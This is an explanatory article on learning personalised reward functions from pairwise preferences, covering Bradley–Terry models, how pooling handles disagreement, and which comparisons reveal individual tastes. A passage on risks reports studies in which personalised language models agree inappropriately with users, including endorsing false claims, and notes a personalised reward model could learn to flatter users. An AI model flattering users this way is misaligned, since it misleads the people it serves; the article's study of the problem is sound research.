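# Learning individual reward functions from pairwise preferences, and which comparisons are informative

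## What does it mean to learn a separate reward function for each person?

A language model trained only to predict text may continue a question instead of answering it. Developers turn it into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of the model's answers to train it further. These judgements are usually comparisons, also called pairs, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a number, and then adjust the language model to produce responses with higher numbers.

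Standard practice pools everyone's choices and fits one shared reward model to them, which gives a response the same score whoever is asking. The score from a personalised reward model also depends on the user, meaning anyone whose preferences a developer tries to model, including paid annotators. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) writes the shared reward function as r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y, and the personalised one as r(x, y, u), where u is the user. The dataset must therefore record who made each choice.

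### From comparisons to a trained language model

Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF), divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the original model against the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on problems with checkable answers. Lambert says its main role is to teach style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, and people plausibly differ most on these.

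The reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single score. What connects scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from the statistics of paired comparisons. It sets the chance that a person prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two scores matters. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 3.1 means nothing by itself. Training minimises the loss

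−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

averaged over all the comparisons in the dataset.

Suppose a partly trained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model gives A a 69% chance of being chosen. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the person picks B, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training on a choice of A widens the gap, with a gradient of size 0.31, and training on a choice of B narrows it, with a gradient of size 0.69. These gradients cancel when 69% of the answers favour A. So if many people compare the same pair, and the model can fit that pair's scores freely, its predicted probability for A will match the proportion of people who chose A.

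In the last step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution in closed form. The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly the optimisation favours high reward. Because the formula is exponential in reward, a small difference in scores can greatly change how likely the model is to give one response over another.

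### What pooling does to disagreement

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) consider a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A developer who does not distinguish between users can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, or sample the answers in proportion to their support, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. However often the model gives the majority's answer, only 49% to 51% of people on average get the answer they prefer.

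A shared reward model fitted to choices that split 51 to 49 ends up with a reward gap of ln(51/49), or about 0.04. Indifference would produce nearly the same gap, yet everyone in the population may feel strongly. Halpern and colleagues report a formal result that, with only one comparison per annotator, no method can distinguish a population that does not care from one that splits evenly between strong opposing preferences.

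The tiny gap can produce a large difference in how often the trained model gives each answer. If the starting model gives the two answers equal probability, and we ignore all other responses, the trained model gives the majority's answer 51% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 50, and 98% when β is 100.

With more than two candidate responses, pooling amounts to a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues show that, given unlimited data and complete freedom in assigning scores, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative. This rule favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. A developer who can ship only one model might reasonably want that compromise, but critics in the social-choice literature object that it is built into the training objective without anyone having stated it.

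### Choosing after learning who the user is

Barreto and colleagues describe the possible gain from personalisation as a game. A player must pick one of two responses, A or B, and wins if a randomly drawn user prefers it. Let z be the probability that a particular user prefers A, and let E denote the average over users. A player who must choose before the draw can win at most max(E[z], 1 − E[z]) of the time. A player who sees the user first can win E[max(z, 1 − z)] of the time, and

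E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z]).

This holds because, for each user, max(z, 1 − z) is at least as large as both z and 1 − z, so its average is at least as large as the average of either.

Knowing which user is choosing between A and B makes guesses about their choice more accurate only if some users are more likely to prefer A and others B. For example, if four users prefer A with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.525, so a predictor that can't identify the user should always guess A and is right 52.5% of the time. A predictor that can identify the user guesses A for the first two and B for the others, with chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 of being right, and is right 82.5% of the time overall. If the probabilities of preferring A are instead 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, both predictors always guess A and are right 75% of the time.

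The inequality assumes that the player knows every z exactly. A real personalised model has to estimate these probabilities from limited data, and a bad estimate can leave a user worse off than the majority's answer would. Barreto and colleagues account for this risk in their analysis. When all users share the same preferences, distinguishing between them does not lower the best achievable error, and a model that can do so may in general need more training examples to perform as well as one that cannot.

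### The shared part and the individual part

Most people want a correct answer, while fewer agree on how formal it should be. One natural way to express this is to write a person's reward as a part common to everyone plus a personal deviation. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, do so explicitly:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u).

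Here e(x, y) is the long list of numbers a pretrained model uses to represent the prompt and response, and V reduces it to a few qualities. The sum w̄ + δ_u is the user vector, a short list of weights for how much user u values each quality. Everyone shares w̄, and δ_u is how user u differs from it. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a shared reward model, which can be compared with the full model to measure what the individual part contributes.

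The idea is older than language models. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) modelled crowdsourced comparisons with a common utility function that most annotators follow, but a small subset strongly deviates from.

For example, suppose the reward depends on only two qualities, with shared weights of 2 for accuracy and 0 for formality. Ana's deviation adds 1 to the weight on formality, and Ben's subtracts 1.

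| How response A differs from B | Ana's reward gap and chance of choosing A | Ben's reward gap and chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| One unit more accurate | 2 (88%) | 2 (88%) |
| One unit more formal | 1 (73%) | −1 (27%) |
| One unit more accurate and one more formal | 3 (95%) | 1 (73%) |

The first and last rows are consensus pairs, on which all users prefer the same response. The middle row is a disputed pair, on which users prefer different responses. "Prefer" here means to choose with a probability above one half, since under the Bradley–Terry model even Ana sometimes picks the casual answer. On the disputed pair, the shared weights give a gap of zero and so predict a probability of one half for each response, which matches the average of the two users but is wrong for each of them. Dong and colleagues conclude that ordinary training can capture unanimous preferences and that only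 disagreement requires personalisation.

The last row shows that two people can agree on a comparison even if their reward functions differ. Ana and Ben value formality differently, but they agree here because the difference in accuracy outweighs that disagreement.

The split between w̄ and δ_u is also partly a convention, because adding some amount to w̄ and subtracting it from every δ_u leaves all the rewards unchanged. Eldagla and colleagues penalise the size of both parts during training, which selects one of the many splits that fit the data equally well.

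### Known users and new users

Researchers usually measure success by held-out accuracy, which is how often the model predicts the user's choice on comparisons it wasn't trained on. What this measures depends on whose comparisons they hold out.

Researchers can test a model on held-out answers from people whose other answers are in the training data, or on people who are entirely absent from it. Barreto and colleagues call success on the first test intra-user generalisation, which requires applying a person's already learned vector to new prompts and responses. The second test measures inter-user generalisation. A deployed assistant mostly faces this harder problem, because the great majority of its users never labelled any training data. Before a new user has answered anything, the model can use only the part of the reward function that everyone shares. After a few answers, it can estimate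 that person's vector while everything else stays fixed. If the reward is a weighted sum of learned qualities, estimating the vector is ordinary logistic regression on a handful of weights.

The number of comparisons needed to learn a new user's reward function has to be found by experiment. Eldagla and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 comparisons per new user, and Dong and colleagues between 30 and 300. Barreto and colleagues found that 30 were enough to adapt well to simulated users. Each of these users liked or disliked 13 computable properties of a text, such as its length, and ranked responses accordingly without error, which made them more predictable than real people.

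A reward model that works well for known users may not work well for new ones. At one extreme, a developer can train a separate reward model on each person's answers, which may serve that person well but is no help with someone new. In Barreto and colleagues' theoretical bound on prediction error, one part reflects variation between people and shrinks only as the number of people grows, however many comparisons each person contributes. A model trained on ten thousand choices from twenty annotators may therefore predict those annotators' preferences accurately but still do poorly on a new person's.

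### Why some researchers want this, and what worries them

The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who matches no real person well. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the model becomes direct, and the minority gets worse answers whenever the two preferences conflict. The mismatches also accumulate across traits. With three independent traits that each split 60 to 40, only about 22% of people side with the majority on all three. Gârbacea adds that annotators are disproportionately English-speaking, Western and educated, so their average preferences don't represent those of the people who use the models.

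One objection to individual reward functions is that pooled models already satisfy hundreds of millions of people. Gârbacea answers that overall satisfaction hides the users the models serve badly, and that satisfied users have no personalised alternative to compare with. Both points are fair, but the paper's main figure for the benefit, gains of 15–30%, comes from a benchmark of personalised language tasks. It does not show that anyone can recover a person's reward function from comparisons, which the argument for individual reward functions depends on.

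The main worry is that tuning a model to each person may weaken standards that everyone needs. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) raised this worry early and proposed that national and organisational rules should limit what users can personalise. Gârbacea likewise defends "bounded personalization", in which tone, length and level of expertise may vary freely, value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone.

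The formula w̄ + δ_u does not enforce such a boundary. In the toy case, a user whose deviation on accuracy is −3 has a total weight of −1, so the reward model scores the less accurate answer higher. Few people would ask for that outright, but a person who regularly picks the answer that agrees with them produces much the same data. A developer could fix the weight on accuracy for everyone if one of the model's qualities corresponds to accuracy, but the comparisons don't record whether a person chose an answer for its tone or its accuracy.

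There is evidence that the worry is realistic, though much of it comes from studies that put information about the user into the prompt and trained no personal reward function. One such study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 language models on messages that invite agreement. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim, by about 7 percentage points. Another, *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), also found more sycophancy across 13 models, with user profiles as the main cause. Dong and colleagues did train reward models on individual users, and measured losses in safety and reasoning on two of their three datasets.

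Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined three datasets of human comparisons and found only a weak overall preference for the more agreeable response, mostly where agreement was appropriate. This is mildly reassuring about shared reward models, but the result doesn't show how many individuals consistently choose flattery. A personalised model that worked as intended would learn to flatter those people.

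## Which comparisons reveal how a person differs from others?

A personalised reward model can learn how a user deviates from the shared weights only from choices that different users would make with different probabilities. Ana and Ben from the earlier example are equally likely to choose the more accurate of two otherwise identical answers, so that choice doesn't help tell them apart. A comparison is informative if the choice helps identify the user, and information theory provides a measure of how much it helps.

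### The information in one answer

The measure starts from entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If a person chooses the first of two responses with probability p, the entropy of the choice is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.47 bits when p is 0.9, and 0 when the choice is certain. Now let p_u be the probability that user u prefers the first response, and let E again denote the average over users. The information in the comparison is

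I = h(E[p_u]) − E[h(p_u)].

The first term is our uncertainty about the answer when we don't know who is answering. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we did know. Their difference, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the user's identity. Mutual information is symmetric, so I is also the average amount by which the answer reduces our uncertainty about the user. One answer can supply at most 1 bit, as *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) points out. Singling out one of 1,000 equally common types of user therefore takes at least ten answers, and more if people sometimes choose inconsistently.

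The measure comes from the design of scientific experiments. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived it from Shannon's information theory for cases where the aim is to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. The experimenter starts with a probability distribution over the unknown quantities and chooses the experiment expected to reduce that uncertainty most. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) credits Bernardo with justifying the measure through decision theory in 1979. When a developer applies the measure to a new user, the comparison is the experiment, the user is the unknown quantity, and the population supplies the starting distribution.

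Lindley's criterion is hard to compute directly, because it requires calculating the uncertainty about all the parameters after each possible answer. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) rearranged it into the form above, which needs only the entropies of answers, and extended it to pairwise preferences. They called the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It favours questions for which each plausible setting of the parameters gives a confident prediction, but different settings give conflicting predictions.

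### Four pairs and two types of user

Suppose a population contains two equally common types of user. The table gives the information in four possible pairs.

| Type 1's chance of preferring the first response | Type 2's chance | Share of votes for the first response | Entropy of the average answer | Average entropy of each type's answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
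| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 75% | 0.81 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.09 bits |

Of the two pairs that split the vote evenly, only one helps identify a person's type, so an even split is not enough to make a comparison informative. Both types choose at random on one pair, so an answer gives no information about who gave it. On the other, the types have opposite preferences, and a single answer raises the probability of one type from 50% to 90%. Halpern and colleagues showed that one answer per person cannot distinguish these two situations. The next section explains how repeated answers can.

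Robotics researchers had the same problem when choosing questions for a single user. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied robots that learn a person's reward function by showing two possible movements and asking which is better. A popular earlier method, volume removal, picked the question expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. Its score depends only on how evenly the predicted answers split, so a question answered by coin flip scores the same as one that separates two opposed groups. Bıyık and colleagues proved that the best possible question under volume removal is a choice between two identical movements, which is the worst possible question under mutual information. In their experiments, robots learned faster when questions were chosen by mutual information, and people found those questions easier to answer.

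Both types prefer the first response in the pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. This consensus pair still carries some information because type 1 has the stronger preference. If a user picks the first response, the probability of type 1 rises only from 50% to 60%. If the user picks the second, the probability of type 2 rises from 50% to 80%, but this happens only a quarter of the time. Knowing the user's type would not change the best guess for this pair, but the user's choice could still improve predictions for pairs on which the types disagree.

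Ana and Ben are a similar example. When one response is both more accurate and more formal, Ana chooses it 95% of the time and Ben 73%, so a choice gives 0.07 bits of information about which of them made it. When the responses differ only in formality, Ana and Ben tend to prefer different ones, and a choice gives 0.16 bits.

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) built a language-model dataset with simulated users who each cared about one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. They removed the pairs on which all users agreed or were undecided, because such pairs gave "no information about the user distribution". This is correct for simulated users who always choose the response that scores higher on their quality, since every user is then certain to pick the same response in a pair they agree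 on. Real people choose less consistently, and how often they depart from the consensus can be a weak clue to what they value.

### From types to user vectors

Most personalised reward models place users on a continuum instead of sorting them into types. In an early example, *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues modelled each user's preferences as a weighted sum of preference functions shared by all users. They used the same mutual-information measure to choose which pairs to ask about.

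Let w be a user vector and let Δ be the difference in features between the two responses, with one entry for each quality. The user's reward gap is Δᵀw, so p_u = σ(Δᵀw). Across the population, w has average w̄ and covariance matrix Σ. Each diagonal entry of Σ is the variance in the weight people give one quality, and each off-diagonal entry is the covariance between the weights they give two qualities. The reward gap therefore has average Δᵀw̄ and variance ΔᵀΣΔ.

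A short derivation turns this into an estimate of the information:

1. Let p = σ(Δᵀw̄), the choice probability of a user with average weights. The slope of the logistic function at that point is p(1 − p). If the gaps vary only a little, the choice probabilities have a variance of about [p(1 − p)]² ΔᵀΣΔ.
2. The information is the entropy of an average minus an average of entropies. For small variations, this difference is half the curvature of the entropy function times the variance of the probabilities. With natural logarithms, the curvature has size 1 / [p(1 − p)].
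3. Multiplying these together gives

I ≈ ½ · p(1 − p) · ΔᵀΣΔ.

The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.69 converts it to bits.

The factor ΔᵀΣΔ measures how much the reward gap between the two responses varies from person to person. It is zero when the responses differ only in qualities that everyone values equally. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the average user is undecided, and it shrinks as one response becomes the obvious choice.

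Ana's and Ben's weights on formality are 1 and −1, so their variance is 1. Their weights on accuracy are equal, so that variance is 0. For a pair that differs by one unit of formality, the approximation gives 0.125 nats, or 0.18 bits, close to the exact 0.16. If the more formal response is also one unit more accurate, p rises to 0.88 and the estimate falls to 0.08 bits. So a pair reveals more about someone's taste in style if neither response is clearly better in other ways.

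The approximation works poorly when users differ greatly. For the pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 0.87 bits instead of 0.53, and for more extreme pairs it can exceed the 1 bit that an answer can carry. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, derive a closer formula by treating the unknown parameters as normally distributed. For a single comparison it becomes

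I ≈ ½ ln(1 + p(1 − p) ΔᵀΣΔ),

and the simpler expression is an upper bound on it. The closer formula gives 0.57 bits for the pair with 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.09 bits for the pair with 0.9 and 0.6, which matches the exact value to two decimal places. These two types are not normally distributed, so a match this close is partly luck.

### Learning about one user and telling users apart

Statisticians often use a different quantity, Fisher information, to describe how precisely data determine a parameter. For one Bradley–Terry comparison by one user, it is the matrix

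p(1 − p) ΔΔᵀ,

where p is now that user's own probability of choosing the first response. Adding up these matrices over a user's answers shows which of their weights the answers determine well. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use this sum, plus a small regularisation term, to track their uncertainty about a new user's weights. They report that 10 to 20 well-chosen questions are enough to determine the weights.

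Fisher information about one person's weights doesn't depend on other users. A comparison between a more and a less accurate answer has a Fisher information of 0.105 about Ana's weight on accuracy, so it would help someone estimate that weight with no prior knowledge of it. The same comparison can't distinguish Ana from Ben, because both have a weight of 2. Multiplying the Fisher matrix by Σ and adding up the diagonal of the product gives p(1 − p) ΔᵀΣΔ, which is twice the approximate information. The population measure is therefore Fisher information weighted by how much people vary.

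As a user answers questions, Σ should describe the remaining uncertainty about that user. In the approximation Kirsch and Gal use, each answer adds p(1 − p) ΔΔᵀ to the inverse of Σ. This reduces uncertainty in the direction of Δ, so repeating a similar question reveals less each time.

### Why many answers on one issue can leave another untouched

Suppose users vary independently in how much they like formality and how much they like warnings and caveats, and the weight on formality is normally distributed with a variance of 1. If a question compares two responses that differ by one unit of formality, and the average user is undecided between them, the answer gives about 0.16 bits of information about a user's weight on formality. By the closer formula, ten such questions give 0.90 bits and a hundred give 2.35. Adding up the simpler approximation would give 18 bits for the hundred, because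 it counts every question as if it were the first. Kirsch and Gal warn about this overcounting when a developer chooses questions in batches.

If the two responses in every pair contain the same number of caveats, even a hundred answers provide no information about how much the user likes caveats. The entry for caveats in Δ is zero, so that weight drops out of Δᵀw and has no effect on any choice. Users may disagree strongly about every pair, but only because they differ in how much formality they like.

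*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Comparisons give direct evidence only about the directions in weight space that their reward differences span, so n comparisons can cover at most n directions, and repetitive ones cover fewer. For example, if every formal response in a dataset also contains more caveats, the answers reveal only a combination of the weights on formality and caveats. Someone who likes formality and equally dislikes caveats would then look like someone who cares about neither.

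An exception occurs when the two tastes are correlated in the population. Shen and colleagues note that evidence about one direction can then shift beliefs about another through the prior distribution. If the two weights are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, knowing a user's exact weight on formality removes 64% of the variance in their weight on caveats. With a correlation of 0.3, it removes only 9%. This indirect evidence reflects what similar people tend to like, so it will be wrong for a user with an unusual combination of tastes.

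The choice of users matters as well as the choice of pairs. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that a learner must observe people whose weights vary in the directions that matter for individual recommendations. If everyone in the training data has the same taste for caveats, no set of comparisons will show that future users may differ on it.

### How often a user meets a disputed pair

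Developers often have to work with whatever pairs a user happened to answer. Suppose 10% of the pairs in a dataset are disputed and each user answers 15 pairs at random. The probability that a user meets no disputed pair is

0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21.

About one user in five would therefore answer only consensus pairs. The average user would see 1.5 disputed pairs, and 55% of users would see at most one.

Fifteen comparisons per user is realistic. Eldagla and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset of feedback on value-laden prompts from people in 75 countries. Its test split has a median of 15 comparisons per user and a range of 8 to 32. If 10% of pairs were disputed, a user with 8 comparisons would have a 43% chance of seeing no disputed pairs, and a user with 32 would have a 3% chance.

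Random pairs are less likely to cover several issues than one. If half the disputed pairs concern formality and half concern caveats, only 28% of users who answer 15 random pairs will see at least one of each.

Consider again the two equally common types, and suppose they choose the first response with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on every disputed pair but behave identically on consensus pairs. After a user answers 15 random pairs, the best guess about their type would be right about 83% of the time. If the types instead had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 on consensus pairs, 15 answers to those pairs alone would make the best guess right about 93% of the time. Many weakly informative answers can therefore identify a user's type more reliably than one or two strongly informative answers.

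That calculation assumes that the developer knows the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 accurately and that they depend only on the user's type. In practice, a tired or careless person also departs from the consensus more often. This is less of a problem for disputed pairs, because carelessness makes someone's choices more random but doesn't reverse their preference.

### What consensus pairs are good for

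Consensus pairs are the main evidence about the part of the reward function that everyone shares. If all users value accuracy equally, each user's answers to questions about accuracy are equally good evidence about the shared weight, so a developer can pool them. Suppose the true weight is 2, and 1,000 people each answer 15 questions in which one response is one unit more accurate than the other. The pooled answers estimate the weight with a standard error of about 0.03, compared with about 0.8 for one person's 15 answers.

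Pooling also helps predict the choices of people who contributed no data. Eldagla and colleagues fitted their model to 140 users of another dataset, Community Alignment, and tested it on 60 others. The shared part alone predicted the new users' choices about 3 percentage points more accurately than the pretrained reward model the team started from. All the training comparisons contributed to the shared part, including disputed ones, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of consensus pairs.

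Poddar and colleagues used a synthetic dataset about pets in which two simulated users agreed on the best and worst of four animals but ranked the middle two in opposite orders. A reward model shared by both users was right on about 95% of the comparisons in the full dataset, but on only 63% in a version containing just the comparisons on which the users disagreed.

Consensus pairs also help a developer interpret disputed pairs, because identifying how a person differs from others requires knowing what the others want. Suppose a user is equally likely to be Ana or Ben and chooses a response that is both more accurate and more formal. A model that has correctly learned how much everyone values accuracy attributes most of the choice to accuracy and raises the probability of Ana from 50% to 57%. A model that gives accuracy no weight attributes the whole choice to formality and raises the probability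 to 73%, which is overconfident.

The mutual-information measure can take this uncertainty into account. Houlsby and colleagues separate the unknowns of interest from "nuisance parameters", which affect the answers but are not what the questioner wants to learn. For personalisation, δ_u is of interest and the shared weights are nuisance parameters. The calculation averages each predicted answer over the plausible values of the shared weights before taking its entropy. A comparison then scores highly only if its answer would reveal something about the user despite the uncertainty in the shared weights.

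## When does disagreement in the labels show differing values and not noise?

To calculate how informative a comparison is, a developer must know how likely different users are to choose each response. Many datasets don't show this because they contain one choice per person and don't record who made it. Halpern and colleagues showed that an even split in such data may come from indifference or from two opposed camps, and a personalised model would help only if there are two camps.

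### What anonymous votes leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly what such votes determine. They code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Let m be the average answer a person would give if asked the same question many times, so that m = 2p_u − 1 in the earlier notation. Three quantities describe how a population responds to one comparison:

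- μ is the average of m over all people. The share of votes for A is (1 + μ)/2.
- τ is the variance of m between people, which measures persistent disagreement.
- α is the chance that a person has no strict preference and picks a response only because the form demands one. The model assumes that such a person picks at random.

Anonymous votes determine μ and nothing else. They are compatible with every τ and α that satisfy

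α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

These limits hold because if someone has no preference a fraction a of the time, their average answer can't be further from zero than 1 − a. The proof constructs a population for every permitted combination. Given two populations with the same μ, any test based on votes alone will be wrong at least half the time on one of them, however many votes it uses.

The table shows four populations in which A gets 70% of the votes.

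| Population | Votes for A | Chance that a person gives the same answer twice | Answers of "no preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference: everyone picks A 70% of the time | 70% | 58% | 0% |
| Two camps: 70% of people always pick A, 30% always pick B | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Partly indifferent: 40% of people always pick A, 60% guess | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Wavering: everyone guesses 60% of the time and otherwise picks A | 70% | 58% | 60% |

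Only the population with two camps includes anyone who prefers B. In the other three, a model that always gives A serves everyone as well as a personalised model could.

### Repeated questions and a "no preference" option

Asking the same person twice reveals τ. Once we fix the person, the two answers are independent and each averages m, so their product averages m². Over the whole population this comes to μ² + τ, whereas the product of two different people's answers averages μ². It follows that

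(how often two people disagree) − (how often one person disagrees with themselves) = τ/2.

Two people disagree 42% of the time in all four populations. In the population split into two camps, nobody changes their answer, so τ is 0.84. In the population with a mild preference, people contradict their own answers as often as they disagree with others, so τ is zero.

The identity holds only if the two answers are independent given the person. Noise will look like real preference if people remember their first answer and repeat it, or if they habitually click the response on the left and the responses stay on the same sides. Waiting a few days before asking again and swapping the sides reduces both problems.

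A "no preference" option measures α directly, so it can separate mild preference from wavering, which repeats can't do. It can't separate mild preference from two camps, so a developer needs both repeats and the option to tell all four populations apart. Offering the option may also change how people answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites survey research in which adding "I don't know" dramatically shifted the distribution of responses.

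Estimating τ for a single comparison takes a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a developer who personalises if τ exceeds 0.15 and asks for more information if α exceeds 0.15. The true values were at least 0.13 away from these thresholds. At that distance, their guarantee for one comparison at 95% confidence requires about 9,000 repeated pairs of answers and 36,000 single answers. The simulations needed only 512 single answers and at most 64 of each additional kind. But usually only a handful of annotators label each comparison, far fewer than even the simulations needed, so it is more realistic to estimate the average τ over many comparisons.

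### Several answers from each known user

If the dataset records who answered, a user's answers to different questions can largely replace repeated questions. Someone who picks the more formal response on nine prompts out of ten probably likes formality, even if they never saw the same pair twice.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, note that one user's choices can determine all of that user's weights if the pairs cover as many independent directions as there are weights. They consider this impractical for realistic reward models, which have thousands of features. Personalised reward models avoid the problem by giving each user only a few weights, but any taste those weights can't express will look like noise.

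### Asking for the best of three

Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that anonymous pairwise votes can't reveal the distribution of weights in a population, even with infinitely many users. Suppose half the users have weights w and half have −w. Since σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, votes on every pair split 50 to 50, just as they would in a population with no preferences. More generally, anonymous votes reveal only how many more people hold a given set of weights than hold its opposite.

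Asking each person for the best of three responses removes this ambiguity. Suppose half the population likes formality, as Ana does, and half dislikes it, as Ben does. They see three equally accurate responses: one formal, one casual, and one neutral, which is two units from each of the others. With three options, the Bradley–Terry model extends to choice probabilities proportional to e^score. Ana picks the formal response 87% of the time and the neutral one 12%, while Ben picks the casual response 87% of the time and the neutral one 12%. The whole population therefore chooses formal, neutral and casual 44%, 12% and 44% of the time, whereas indifferent people would choose each a third of the time.

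The general theorem comes from econometrics, where Fox and colleagues proved it in 2012. It makes four assumptions:

1. People choose among at least three options.
2. Extreme weights are rare enough for the moments of the distribution (its mean, variance and so on) to determine it.
3. The features vary freely in every direction, including around the point where the options are identical.
4. The options a person sees are independent of that person's tastes.

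The moments can be recovered from how choice probabilities respond to small differences between options. With only two options, the variance and the other even moments cannot be recovered this way. The fourth assumption is doubtful for datasets such as PRISM, in which people wrote their own prompts.

The practical gain so far is modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per user. Their method guesses each user's type and trains a model for each type. For the opposed types, it reached accuracies of 52% and 55% from pairs and 58% for both from triples. Models trained on plentiful data with the true types reached 76% and 77%. (The word "ternary" in their subtitle refers to three responses. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, use it for a choice between two responses with ties allowed.)

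The ambiguity can remain even when everyone chooses consistently. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every voter has a fixed ranking of a, b and c. In the first population, all six rankings are equally common. In the second, half the voters rank a first, b second and c last, and the other half rank them in reverse. Voters in both populations split evenly on every pair. When they choose the best of all three, a third of the first population chooses each option, but nobody in the second chooses b.

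Ouaguenouni and colleagues also prove that three options aren't always enough either. For any k, there are two populations that give identical answers to every question with up to k options but different answers to some question with k + 1. The econometrics theorem avoids this by assuming that rewards are weighted sums of features and that errors follow the logistic form. Pairs are enough if preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that the options lie along a line and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Pairs are also enough under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, but that model gives everyone the same scores and so rules out the camps a developer is looking for.

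### Learning the average reward

A developer who must ship one model might want the highest average reward, but the option with the most votes may not have it. Suppose 70% of users prefer A with a reward gap of 1, and 30% prefer B with a gap of 4. A wins 52% of the votes, but B's average reward is higher by 0.5.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that anonymous votes can't determine the average reward, and that pairing each label with another from the same user allows an approximate correction. For the ideal case in which every type of user labels every pair, they found a correct training objective that fits the language model directly, without reward models, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. For a single user, the odds of choosing A over B are e raised to the reward gap. The odds of everyone choosing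 A versus everyone choosing B are therefore e raised to the sum of the gaps, which gives the average. Shirali and colleagues prove that no correct objective of this kind can use the remaining pairs, so using all the data would require training individual reward models.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many times each user must compare two language models on the same task to rank the models by average utility. They assume bounded utilities, a known level of randomness in the choices, and independent repeats. If the smallest difference in average utility is Δ (here a number, not the earlier feature vector), it is necessary and sufficient for the number of repeats per user and task to grow in proportion to log(1/Δ).

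Their proof writes a user's reward gap, in logistic units, as a series in the choice probability p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k) / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

With d repeats, a developer can estimate the first d terms without bias. The remaining terms shrink exponentially with d, because bounded utilities keep p away from 0 and 1. For a true gap of 1, the estimate averages 0.46 with one answer, 0.93 with five and 0.99 with ten. A more obvious method is to estimate each user's gap, force it into the permitted range and average the results. This cuts off overestimates at the edge of the range but not underestimates, which creates a bias that raises the requirement to the order of 1/Δ².

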